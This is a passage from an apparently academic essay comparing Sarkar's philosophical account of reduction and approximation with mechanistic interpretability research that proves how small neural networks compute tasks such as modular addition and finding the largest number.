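In the chapter *Types of reduction*, Sarkar (1998) therefore focuses on two questions that he calls substantive: how scientists represent the system, and what exactly they have to assume about objects and their interactions for the explanation to work. He thinks that formal questions, such as whether a bridge law has to state an identity, "pale into insignificance" next to these.

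### Weak, abstract and strong reductions

Sarkar judges whether an explanation is a reduction by three criteria, which Kaiser quotes in full:

- Fundamentalism: the explanatory factors come from a different domain, and the feature to be explained results only from the rules of that domain.
- Abstract hierarchy: the representation arranges the system in levels, for reasons independent of the explanation, and the explanatory factors are properties of things at lower levels.
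- Spatial hierarchy: these are levels in physical space, so that things at a lower level are parts of things at a higher one.

An explanation that meets only the criterion of fundamentalism is a weak reduction. If it also has an abstract hierarchy, it is an abstract hierarchical reduction, and if the hierarchy is spatial, it is a strong reduction. Sarkar distinguishes five types of reduction but regards these three as the most important.

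Sarkar's example of weak reduction is the study of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. This kind of analysis treats the genotype, an organism's genetic make-up, as a single factor with no internal structure. In another chapter, *Reduction and classical genetics*, he writes that genetics would be "in a sorry state" if it had no other way to explain anything.

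Classical genetics, which began with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, offers abstract hierarchical reductions. Suppose a pea plant has two alleles (variants of a gene) for flower colour, A and a, and passes one of them at random to each offspring. If we cross two such plants, on average a quarter of the offspring will be AA, half will be Aa and a quarter will be aa. If A is dominant, meaning that one copy is enough to produce its colour, three quarters of the offspring will have that colour.

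In this representation, alleles are at the bottom and traits at the top. Between them are loci (the positions that genes occupy), groups of loci that plants tend to inherit together, and genotypes. The calculation doesn't require Aa to be a physical object with A and a as its parts. Biologists later found genes on chromosomes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarkar points out that the methods of classical genetics never depended on this. Mendel's rules also don't explain how an allele makes a flower purple.

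In *Reduction and molecular biology*, Sarkar (1998) uses explanations of wholes by their physical parts as examples of strong reduction. One of them concerns the lac operon, a group of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose. A protein called the repressor normally sits on the DNA near these genes and blocks them. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor comes off the DNA and the genes become active. The repressor and the DNA are parts of the cell, and the explanation's rules describe how large molecules bond, change shape and fit together.

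How strictly a reduction's conclusion follows does not depend on whether the reduction is weak or strong. Mendel's figure of three quarters follows exactly from his rules and the assumption about dominance. The explanation of the lac operon is a strong reduction, but it depends on rough ideas about the shapes of molecules.

### Six questions about an approximation

Sarkar wants to know which approximations an explanation contains and how serious they are. Francese and Folguera report six questions he uses to classify these approximations. The examples below are from several sciences, and some come from Needham's discussion of approximation in physics and chemistry.

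1. Is the approximation explicit? Anyone who replaces the sine of an angle with the angle itself, as in the pendulum formula, can see the replacement on the page. But biologists often use "gene" both for whatever makes an inherited difference to a trait and for a stretch of DNA, without mentioning the switch. Sarkar calls this a confusion, while Francese and Folguera think it is better seen as an approximation.
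2. Can anyone correct it, in practice or at least in principle? Astronomers corrected Kepler's ellipses by calculating how the planets pull on one another. Biologists could in principle replace "the rest of the cell" with a full molecular description, but in practice nobody has one.
3. Can anyone estimate its effect? The derivation of the Boltzmann distribution uses Stirling's approximation, ln N! ≈ N ln N − N, where N! is the product of all the whole numbers up to N. The formula is 14 per cent too low for N = 10 and 0.9 per cent too low for N = 100. For the 10²³ or so molecules in a few litres of gas, the error is far too small to matter.
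4. Is it justified, mathematically or in some other way? Stirling's approximation has a mathematical proof. The Born–Oppenheimer approximation, in which chemists treat the nuclei of a molecule as fixed while they calculate what its electrons do, has a physical justification: even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron.
5. Does it depend on context? Constant gravitational acceleration is a good assumption for a dropped stone. For a satellite 400 kilometres up, the true acceleration is about 11 per cent lower than on the ground.
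6. Does it assume something contrary to fact? An exact ellipse for a planet's orbit does, because it ignores the pull of the other planets. Stirling's approximation does not, since it is only about numbers.

Francese and Folguera suggest that an approximation need not trouble a philosopher if every question about it has a good answer, but that other approximations might. For two approximations from Sarkar's own subject, only some of the questions have good answers.

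### Atoms as hard spheres

Molecular biologists often explain why one molecule binds to another by saying that the two fit together like a key in a lock. To make this precise, they treat atoms as rigid balls with definite surfaces. Chemists and physicists know that an atom's electrons actually form a cloud that thins out gradually, and that two clouds can overlap a little if pushed together.

We can estimate how much difference this makes with a common formula for the energy of two uncharged atoms at a distance r, the Lennard-Jones potential:

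V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here σ is the distance at which V is zero, and ε is the energy needed to pull the atoms apart from the distance at which V is lowest, about 1.12σ. If atoms were hard spheres of diameter σ, no amount of energy could bring them closer than σ. According to the formula, bringing them 10 per cent closer than σ takes about 6.6ε, and 20 per cent closer about 43ε, so atoms are fairly hard but not perfectly hard.

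The approximation is therefore explicit, correctable and open to estimation, and the steep rise in energy justifies it physically. However, it is contrary to fact and depends on context. Hard and soft spheres give the same answer when a molecule is far too big for a gap, but when it is only a few per cent too big, hard spheres rule out a fit that might be possible with real atoms.

The formula used for the correction is also an approximation. The sixth power has a basis in theory, but physicists chose the twelfth largely because it is convenient to calculate. They usually get σ and ε by fitting the formula to data.

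### Penetrance set to one

The penetrance of a genotype is the share of individuals with that genotype who show the trait. Geneticists use it in linkage analysis to locate a gene. They count how often the trait separates from a marker, an inherited difference whose position they know, when parents pass on their genes. The less often the two separate, the closer the gene is to the marker. The analysis is simplest if penetrance is one, because then every healthy child must lack the disease allele.

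Suppose one copy of an allele can cause a disease, one parent has one copy, and the other has none. The marker is right next to the gene, so the two never separate. Half the children inherit both the allele and the marker. If all of these children become ill, the researcher counts no separations and correctly concludes that the gene is next to the marker.

Now suppose the true penetrance is 0.8. A fifth of the carriers stay healthy, and they make up 10 per cent of all the children. A researcher who still assumes a penetrance of one will count each of them as a case in which the marker and the gene separated. The gene will seem to be about 10 units from the marker on the genetic map, where one unit means separation in 1 per cent of children.

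This approximation is also false in many cases, but we can estimate its effect and correct it by using the real penetrance, if we know it. The approximation depends on context because an allele's effect can vary with a person's other genes, so a penetrance value that is right for one population may be wrong for another.

### What replaces deduction

Sarkar returned to Nagel in 2015 and was more favourable to him than before. In *Nagel on reduction*, he agrees that a reduction is an explanation. He also defends Nagel against the objection from multiple realisation, that the same higher-level property can arise from different lower-level arrangements. But he rejects the requirement of logical deduction and would replace it with a broader class of inferences that allow several kinds of approximation. He thinks that even in 1970 Nagel did not see how much of his model was affected by approximation.

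Sarkar's account is close to Needham's proposal to admit numerical methods alongside deduction, but the two disagree about assumptions such as hard spheres. Needham would allow Stirling's approximation as a step in the reasoning because it adds no claim about the physical world. The hard-sphere assumption does add one, so he would list it as a premise and count it as part of the reducing theory. Sarkar can treat both as approximations while noting that only the hard-sphere assumption is contrary to fact. Needham's approach seems better for identifying what an explanation assumes. Sarkar's is better suited to judging how much error an assumption introduces, since a true but badly estimated premise can introduce more error than a false one whose effect is tiny.

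The philosopher John Norton draws a related distinction in *Approximation and Idealization* (2011). He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system being studied, and an idealisation as another system, real or imaginary, whose properties provide such a description. For example, "the acceleration is roughly constant" describes a real stone inexactly, while a perfectly flat, endless Earth with constant gravity would be an idealisation. Up to now we have used "idealisation" more broadly, for any simplifying assumption known to be false, even if it doesn't describe a whole other system.

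Norton cares about the difference because the other system sometimes describes the original one badly. As an ellipsoid with a circular cross-section of radius 1 at its middle gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. That number is a good approximation for any very long ellipsoid. The infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 that we naturally picture at the end of this process is a bad idealisation of the ellipsoid, because the cylinder's ratio is 2.

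Physicists meet the same problem when they explain why water boils abruptly. In thermodynamics, a certain quantity jumps at the boiling point, but in the theory of molecules the corresponding quantity changes smoothly unless the number of molecules is infinite. Some philosophers, including Robert Batterman, conclude that the explanation has to assume infinitely many molecules. That would make it an approximation that nobody can correct, even in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others reply that a large finite number of molecules behaves in almost the same way, so the assumption is a convenience. This reply is persuasive if we want to explain what anyone could observe, since no experiment could tell an extremely steep change from a jump.

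### Reduction by taking a limit

An approximation is much less vague when we can say how its error shrinks, as we can with the series for a falling body. Nickles thought that Nagel's model suited theories about different levels, while reduction by a limit recovers an older theory from its successor. This kind of reduction shows why the old theory worked and can help scientists construct the new one.

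The standard example is momentum. Newton's formula is p = mv, and in Albert Einstein's special relativity it becomes p = γmv, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

and c is the speed of light. When v is much smaller than c, γ is almost exactly 1 and Newton's formula returns.

| Speed | γ | How far Newton's momentum is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | 1.000000005 | 0.0000005% |
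| One tenth of c | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| Half of c | 1.155 | 13% |
| Nine tenths of c | 2.294 | 56% |

At a tenth of the speed of light, the second term of the series removes nearly all of the error.

Nickles required the limit to make physical sense. Letting v become small meets this requirement because most things around us are slow compared with light. We get hard spheres by replacing the 12 in the Lennard-Jones formula with larger and larger numbers, until the repulsion becomes a solid wall at the distance σ. This limit is mathematically valid but doesn't make physical sense, because the formulas with larger exponents don't describe real atoms. It doesn't tell us how wrong hard spheres are for carbon, so we have to compare them with the energies of actual carbon atoms to find out.

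### Reduction or curve fitting

If explanations may contain approximations, we need a way to distinguish a reduction from a curve fitted to the answer. For any ten measurements taken at different times, for example, some polynomial with at most ten coefficients passes through all of them, whatever process produced the measurements.

Sarkar's six questions do not exclude a polynomial fitted to data, which does better on them than the hard-sphere model. The 

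polynomial is an explicit approximation, and we can correct it by adding terms. If the measurements are of a known smooth function, we can estimate the polynomial's error. The Weierstrass theorem of 1885 justifies it mathematically, since it shows that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a finite interval as closely as we like. The polynomial also requires no assumptions contrary to fact, because it requires none about the system. Its one weakness is context, since it may be useless outside the range of the data.

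Sarkar's fundamentalism criterion excludes the polynomial, even as a weak reduction, because its coefficients don't refer to anything in a more basic domain. But this is easy to get around by giving a fitted number the name of something in that domain.

Penetrance can be used in this way. Suppose 10 per cent of the children of people with some condition also have it. If a single dominant allele with a penetrance of one caused the condition, and each affected parent had one copy, the figure should be about 50 per cent, so that hypothesis is wrong. But if we can choose the penetrance, setting it to 0.2 gives exactly 10 per cent. If the figure had been 30 per cent, we would have chosen 0.6. The allele still comes from the right domain and is at the bottom of the right hierarchy, and the figure follows from Mendel's rules. But no figure up to 50 per cent could now count against the explanation,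 even though replacing a false approximation with a more flexible one looks like an improvement.

Sarkar warned that incomplete penetrance and variable expressivity (differences in how strongly a trait shows) can lead to spurious explanations, especially for complex human conditions such as schizophrenia and depression. The question about justification is the most likely of his six to expose such explanations, but only if the justification has to come from something other than the fit.

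We can get such evidence here. If the penetrance really is 0.2, many healthy children carry the allele, and about 10 per cent of the children of affected people should have the condition, compared with about 4.4 per cent of the children of their healthy brothers and sisters. We got the value 0.2 from one generation, so we can test it on the next. If only 1 per cent of the healthy siblings' children had the condition, that would count against the explanation.

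The hard-sphere model of atoms has passed a test of this sort. In 1963 G. N. Ramachandran and colleagues used it to calculate how far a protein's backbone can twist before its atoms collide. They took the sizes of the atoms from crystals of small molecules, and the twists that biologists later measured in proteins mostly fall within the calculated limits. Atoms are not really hard spheres, but nobody had adjusted the model to fit those proteins.

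The criteria by themselves are less demanding. Francese and Folguera compare sickle-cell anaemia, where a single change in the DNA accounts for the disease, with depression, where the relation between genes and illness is much more complicated. They say that a DNA explanation of either would meet the fundamentalism criterion if it linked sequences to traits. The two explanations would differ in the quality of their approximations. Sarkar gives questions for judging that quality, but no rule for how many unfavourable answers would disqualify an explanation.

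Sarkar says that every explanation involves a derivation, but not necessarily in the logician's sense. Kaiser objects that Sarkar never says what he does mean by the word, or how a derivation differs from reasoning in general. This omission is serious if we want to know whether an explanation derives a behaviour or merely makes it plausible. *Nagel on reduction* partly fills the gap by referring to a class of inferences broader than deduction, but Kaiser could still ask which inferences belong to that class.

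She also sees a tension between Sarkar's neutrality about explanation and his rejection of formal accounts of reduction. She argues that someone who thinks deduction makes an argument explanatory can hardly accept that the argument's form is unimportant for reduction. This objection is weaker, because one could hold that deduction makes something an explanation and that starting from the parts makes it a reduction.

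Some of Needham's criticism is about what scientists put into an approximation. He discusses the chemist R. G. Woolley's objection that the Born–Oppenheimer approximation introduces a molecule's structure "by hand". If chemists fix the nuclei in place and then calculate the molecule's properties, they have used its structure as a premise, so they haven't derived that structure from quantum mechanics alone. Nuclei are heavy, so there is good reason to expect small errors, but the reasoning is still circular. In 1992 Sarkar himself complained that Nagel's model is too liberal about auxiliary assumptions. His own account is open to the same complaint unless it includes some rule against borrowing from the description we want to explain.

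Needham makes a similar point about the lock-and-key explanations in biology. Sarkar describes them as reductions to "macromolecular physics", the rules for how large molecules bond and fit together. Needham says that, by Sarkar's own account, this is not a reduction to chemistry and physics as such, and may even rule one out. Biologists have explained the cell using a description of molecules that already contains approximations, and reducing that description to quantum mechanics is a separate problem. Explanations of neural networks do not face this second problem, because the weights describe the lowest level exactly.

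## Small networks whose behaviour has been derived

If one of the XOR network's tidy weights is slightly off, the rule still follows exactly, as long as we count any output above 0.5 as "true". The same holds when both weights in the last line are off, as in

y = 0.97·h₁ − 1.95·h₂

The output is then 0 for (0, 0), 0.97 when exactly one input is 1, and −0.01 for (1, 1). The equation y = h₁ − 2·h₂ describes this network only approximately, but the rule still holds exactly.

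We don't need to know the weights exactly. The first can be any number a from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second any number b from −2.1 to −1.9. When the inputs sum to 0, the output is 0. When they sum to 1, the output is a, which is at least 0.9. When they sum to 2, the output is 2a + b, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The rule therefore holds for every network with weights in these ranges.

A shorter argument gives the same result. The tidy outputs 0, 1 and 0 are all 0.5 away from the threshold. Changing each weight by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1·h₁ + 0.1·h₂, which is never more than 0.3, so no output crosses the threshold. An approximation can therefore be a step in a strict deduction if we know its maximum error. The average error is not enough, because an average of 0.3 over four inputs allows an error of 1.2 on one of them.

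### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network is a small transformer, the design behind language models, with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes two numbers, a and b, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

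They concluded that the network places numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Replace a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
2. Combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
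4. Do this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the results, giving each a positive weight.

We can prove that this algorithm adds correctly. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and none of the five values of k is a multiple of it, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113. So only the right answer gets the highest total. The proof would work with a single value of k, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998 and the right answer 1. With all five values weighted equally, the best wrong answer scores 2.59 and the right answer 5.

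Whether this network carries out the algorithm is a separate question, and the evidence that it does consists of measurements. The team used Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to check how well a few waves described each part of the network.

| Part of the network | Description | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from neurons to logits | Cosines and sines of wc for the five values of k | Remainder under 0.55% of the size of the whole |
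| What those weights pick out from the neurons | Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance |
| 433 of the 512 neurons | A quadratic formula in the waves for one value of k | Over 85% of each neuron's variance |
| Logits | A weighted sum of the five cosines | 95% of the variance |

The team also replaced the logits with the fitted sum of cosines and measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula outperformed the trained network. This suggests that the 5 per cent that the formula misses is mostly noise that slightly hinders the network.

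We cannot deduce from a 95 per cent fit that the network adds correctly. If we again weight the five cosines equally, the typical unexplained error is about 0.36 per logit, while a wrong answer needs errors that total 2.41. Mistakes therefore look unlikely, but the network produces more than 1.4 million logits over all the questions, and an average cannot rule out a few large errors among them.

The loss is also an average, but it does rule out mistakes. When the network gets a question wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that question, −ln p, is at least 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 questions outside the training set would raise the average to at least 0.00008, more than 300 times the loss the team measured, so the network must have answered all of them correctly. However, this deduction requires running the network on every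 question and does not use the circle.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls the addition algorithm "fully reverse-engineered" and extends it to multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number, so we can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers who looked for the waves suited to addition had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, but only a few frequencies appear when the waves are over the exponents. This supports Sarkar's emphasis on representation, since the same weights seemed to have no simple explanation until someone described the numbers by their exponents.

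### How the neurons double an angle

Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons' inputs and outputs but not how the neurons turn one into the other, so "fully" was too strong a word for the original result. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out that step for a related network that adds modulo 59 using a different algorithm, which other researchers had named "pizza". Training settings can affect which algorithm a network learns, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

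In this network, w is 2πk/59, and the attention heads simply average the two inputs. The average of cos(wa) and cos(wb) is cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2), so the neurons receive only half the angle they need and have to double it. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running every input. Yip and colleagues explained it with an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

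The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its output weights use an angle almost exactly twice as large. Each neuron's contribution is like the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the integral. With infinitely many neurons whose angles were evenly spread, the sum would be exact.

The network has only 512 neurons, so there is an error, which the team bounded without running the network on the inputs. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences takes one pass through the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The team then added an allowance for output angles that are not exactly doubled.

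For the four values of k that the network uses, the proved limits on the relative error are 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48. The actual errors, found by running every case, are 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. The limits are informative, since anything below 1 is better than no explanation, but they are 11 to 16 times too large. This is because many rectangles that are too tall cancel out others that are too short, and the team had no way to account for this without a lot of computation. The team deduced a limit on the error of one layer's calculation, which does not by itself show that the network adds correctly.

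The explanation was also incomplete. The pizza algorithm predicts logits proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)), which accounts for 86 per cent of their variance. Nanda's formula, which omits the first factor, accounts for 98 per cent even though it belongs to a different algorithm, so someone who compared only the formulas with the outputs would have chosen the wrong mechanism. Yip and colleagues traced the pizza formula's poorer fit to weaker waves in the neurons, at twice the main frequency, which help when the first factor is close to zero.

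The team then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 82 per cent of these frequencies the actual errors were all below 0.1.

### Proofs of different lengths

Yip's team used a kind of proof that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Gross and Agrawal's team trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no neurons. On average, the networks answered 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences correctly.

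The networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In a sequence of one 31 and three 30s, the 31 gets about 53 per cent of the attention.

To turn this into a proof, the team wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on accuracy from the weights. For each program, they proved that its result can never exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. The full proof for one network consists of that general argument plus a record of running the program on the network's weights. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the record. The team tried 102 such strategies, including these:

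| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Check pairs, using most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, using less of the explanation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers is never worse for the network than the most harmful of them alone. If the network is right whenever the sequence contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on every sequence we can build from those cases.

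The shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three numbers. Suppose we want the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two numbers at a time. We could find the minimum of each part separately and add them. If f is y and g is −y, with y between 0 and 10, the minima are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. The true sum is always 0, but this method uses y = 0 in f and y = 10 in g. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can move that part of g into f before finding the minima, which gives the correct answer here. This raised the average bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

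The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values most harmful to the network, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This makes the conclusion certain, but it can push the guaranteed accuracy far below the actual accuracy. The table of attention scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number attended to, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table is a product of several smaller tables. When the team simplified each of those separately and assumed the worst about every remainder, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless.

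Errors accumulate like this because a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. 100 errors of 0.01 would then total 1, whereas with random signs they would typically total about 0.1. A proof can rule out the worse case only if someone can show why it doesn't occur, and the team suspects there is often no short reason. They suggest future work could settle for guarantees about the typical case, which would be estimates instead of proofs.

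The rule "the output is the largest number" is false for an average network in this group, which gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, so no one could deduce the rule from the network's weights. The team deduced a weaker statement, that the network gets at least a certain share of sequences right. Similarly, only a version of Galileo's law with a margin of error follows from Newton's theory.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

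There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing a single one. Mathematicians call such a set of rearrangements a group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to find that single rearrangement from the other two. Two earlier teams had studied networks of this kind and published different explanations.

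According to Wu and colleagues, the networks represent rearrangements as movements of a few points in space. In the main case, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement moves every point to a position in the original set. With four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron handles one pair of points. If every pair has a neuron and all the neurons use the same direction in space, the network treats all 14,400 questions alike, so the right answer always outscores the best wrong answer by the same amount.

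The proof uses this symmetry:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and is as close as possible to the real one.
2. Run it once to find the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer.
3. For each question, calculate the most that the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the questions for which the gap is larger than this difference.

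This is the same comparison of gap and error used for the XOR network. The idealised network differs from the real one, but step 3 bounds the difference, so we don't have to assume that the two are the same.

The proved lower bound on accuracy was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. It was about zero for nearly all the rest, so the average was 50.4 per cent. The team found that many of these low-bound networks did not fit the explanation, because some lacked neurons for certain pairs and others used inconsistent directions. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. For one example network the bound was 100 per cent, so in that case the team deduced the rule itself.

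The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running the network on every question took 2.20 seconds. The proof's advantage grows with the size of the group. Six objects have 720 possible rearrangements. With the same number of neurons, running the network on every question would take 216 times as long for six objects as for five, while the proof would take only 36 times as long.

Wu's team also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier explanations, which says that neurons respond identically to certain blocks of rearrangements. The resulting bound was zero for every network. They caution that this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. The explanation's claims about individual neurons are correct, but it does not specify how the neurons work together. Earlier experiments that altered the network's activations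 had not exposed this gap. When Wu's team repeated them on a network that could not work in the proposed way, the results still supported the explanation.

### Whether a shorter proof explains more

For the network that adds modulo 113, running all 12,769 possible inputs proves conclusively that it follows the rule. But Yip and colleagues say that exhaustive enumeration is not an "insight-rich explanation", and they measure understanding by how much computation a proof saves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test of two virtues philosophers look for in explanations: accuracy, measured by the bound, and simplicity, measured by the proof's efficiency.

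This is a good test, but shortness does not make a proof explanatory. Running the XOR network on all four inputs is a short proof, but it does not explain why the rule holds. Gross's second proof is so short partly because the program stores intermediate results and reuses them, which does not explain how the network finds the largest number. A longer proof can even leave less of the network unexplained. Gross and colleagues estimate how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the free values it still has to look up. One of their strategies leaves about half as many of these values as the 70.2 per cent proof but takes about twice as many operations.

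The reason the proof can be short is a better candidate. Wu's proof needs only one run of the idealised network because a fact about the neurons makes all 14,400 questions equivalent. The argument about cosines covers every pair of numbers because 113 is prime. In both cases, one fact covers many inputs, so they don't have to be checked individually. A short proof suggests that somebody has found such a fact. It is stronger evidence when there are more possible inputs, because bookkeeping alone would then not shorten the proof enough.

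Compact proofs also have an advantage over measures of fit because a bad explanation cannot inflate the result. Wu's program returns a valid lower bound whatever explanation we give it, and a wrong explanation only makes the bound weaker. The geneticist, by contrast, can match any figure up to 50 per cent by choosing a value for penetrance. Nagel wanted a reduction to achieve something beyond the deduction itself. Compact proofs do this by saving most of the work of checking every case, and we can measure how much they save.

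### Guarantees for circuits

More recent work on provable guarantees often addresses the narrower question of whether a circuit agrees with the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) answer it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. We can prove such limits by hand for the tidy XOR network. If each input is within 0.1 of its value at (1, 0), their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output lies between 0.8 and 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

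Hadad and colleagues use the verifier to check whether the circuit and the network, given the same input, can ever differ in output by more than a set tolerance. They remove components one at a time and keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement. They tested this on small image networks, for tasks such as recognising digits and traffic signs. All the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout small regions around the chosen images. When the team used sampled images instead of proofs to decide what to remove, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of circuits stayed within it, depending on the task. The circuits found with proofs were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for those found by sampling.

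They also show how removing components one at a time can mislead. For example, if three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and their outputs are combined by XOR, the two copies of x₁ cancel and the result is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the result to x₁ XOR x₂, which makes both copies look essential, but removing both changes nothing.

These deductions establish that a circuit and a network agree over stated regions, but not what the circuit does. The whole network agrees perfectly with itself, so agreement is informative only if the circuit is small enough for someone to understand.

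*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit is stable. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can produce a different circuit. Anani's team repeats the search on many random subsets and keeps only the components that appear consistently. They can then prove, at a stated confidence level, that adding, removing or replacing a few examples would not change the decision about any of those components. The method works with GPT-2, an early language model, as well as with large image networks. However, a stable circuit might explain nothing, since a search that always returned the same ten neurons would also be stable. The better evidence that the circuits are correct is that they were often smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar images, which the team measured but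 did not prove.

### Attempts on larger networks

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to verify circuits in a model the size of GPT-2. One task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and another was to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. Searches for small circuits kept finding ones that failed on a few prompts. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and its successor was right on 255 of 256. A quotation circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt out of 512. A later bracket circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but only by including all 144 of the model's attention heads.

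Somani therefore replaced one of the model's attention heads with a short explicit program and adjusted only the weights attached to it. He had already removed the model's normalisation steps, which are difficult to handle in proofs. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a verifier proved that it chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the prompts would have shown this too. The verifier also proved that the choice stays the same if each of the circuit's final activations changes by up to 0.01, by comparing the gap between the two candidates with the largest effect such changes could have on it.

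This is a strict deduction about a network that Somani partly built. It doesn't show that the original model closes quotations in the same way. When he disabled two relevant heads in the original, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to get the answer. The proof covers only the listed prompts, and the verifier found a counterexample outside the list.

Another obstacle is that people have had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time:

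error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if the layers added no new errors. In tests on a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative limits within single layers but not for the whole model.

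Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. The researchers raised this to 80 per cent by penalising the overlap during training. This made the features easier to reason about, but they described the model less accurately, increasing the crosscoder's error by 20 per cent.

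Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work on one layer at a time. They used a verifier to prove limits on how far a layer of GPT-2 can differ from the simpler network that researchers use to read off its features, when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. The limits are looser in later layers. Deliberately chosen inputs also produced larger actual errors there, so the verifier's caution does not fully explain the trend. Taking the verifier's limits into account when training the simpler network reduced the proved error by about 90 per cent in one layer. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the most active after synonym replacement. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases when a single word was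 replaced.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes compact proofs and provable circuits as methods that currently work on small models, because proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers. The networks in this section that have proofs also perform exactly defined tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 113 or finding the largest of four numbers. A feature that researchers have labelled "pathogen" has no exact definition that a proof could use.

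## What links a component's label to behaviour

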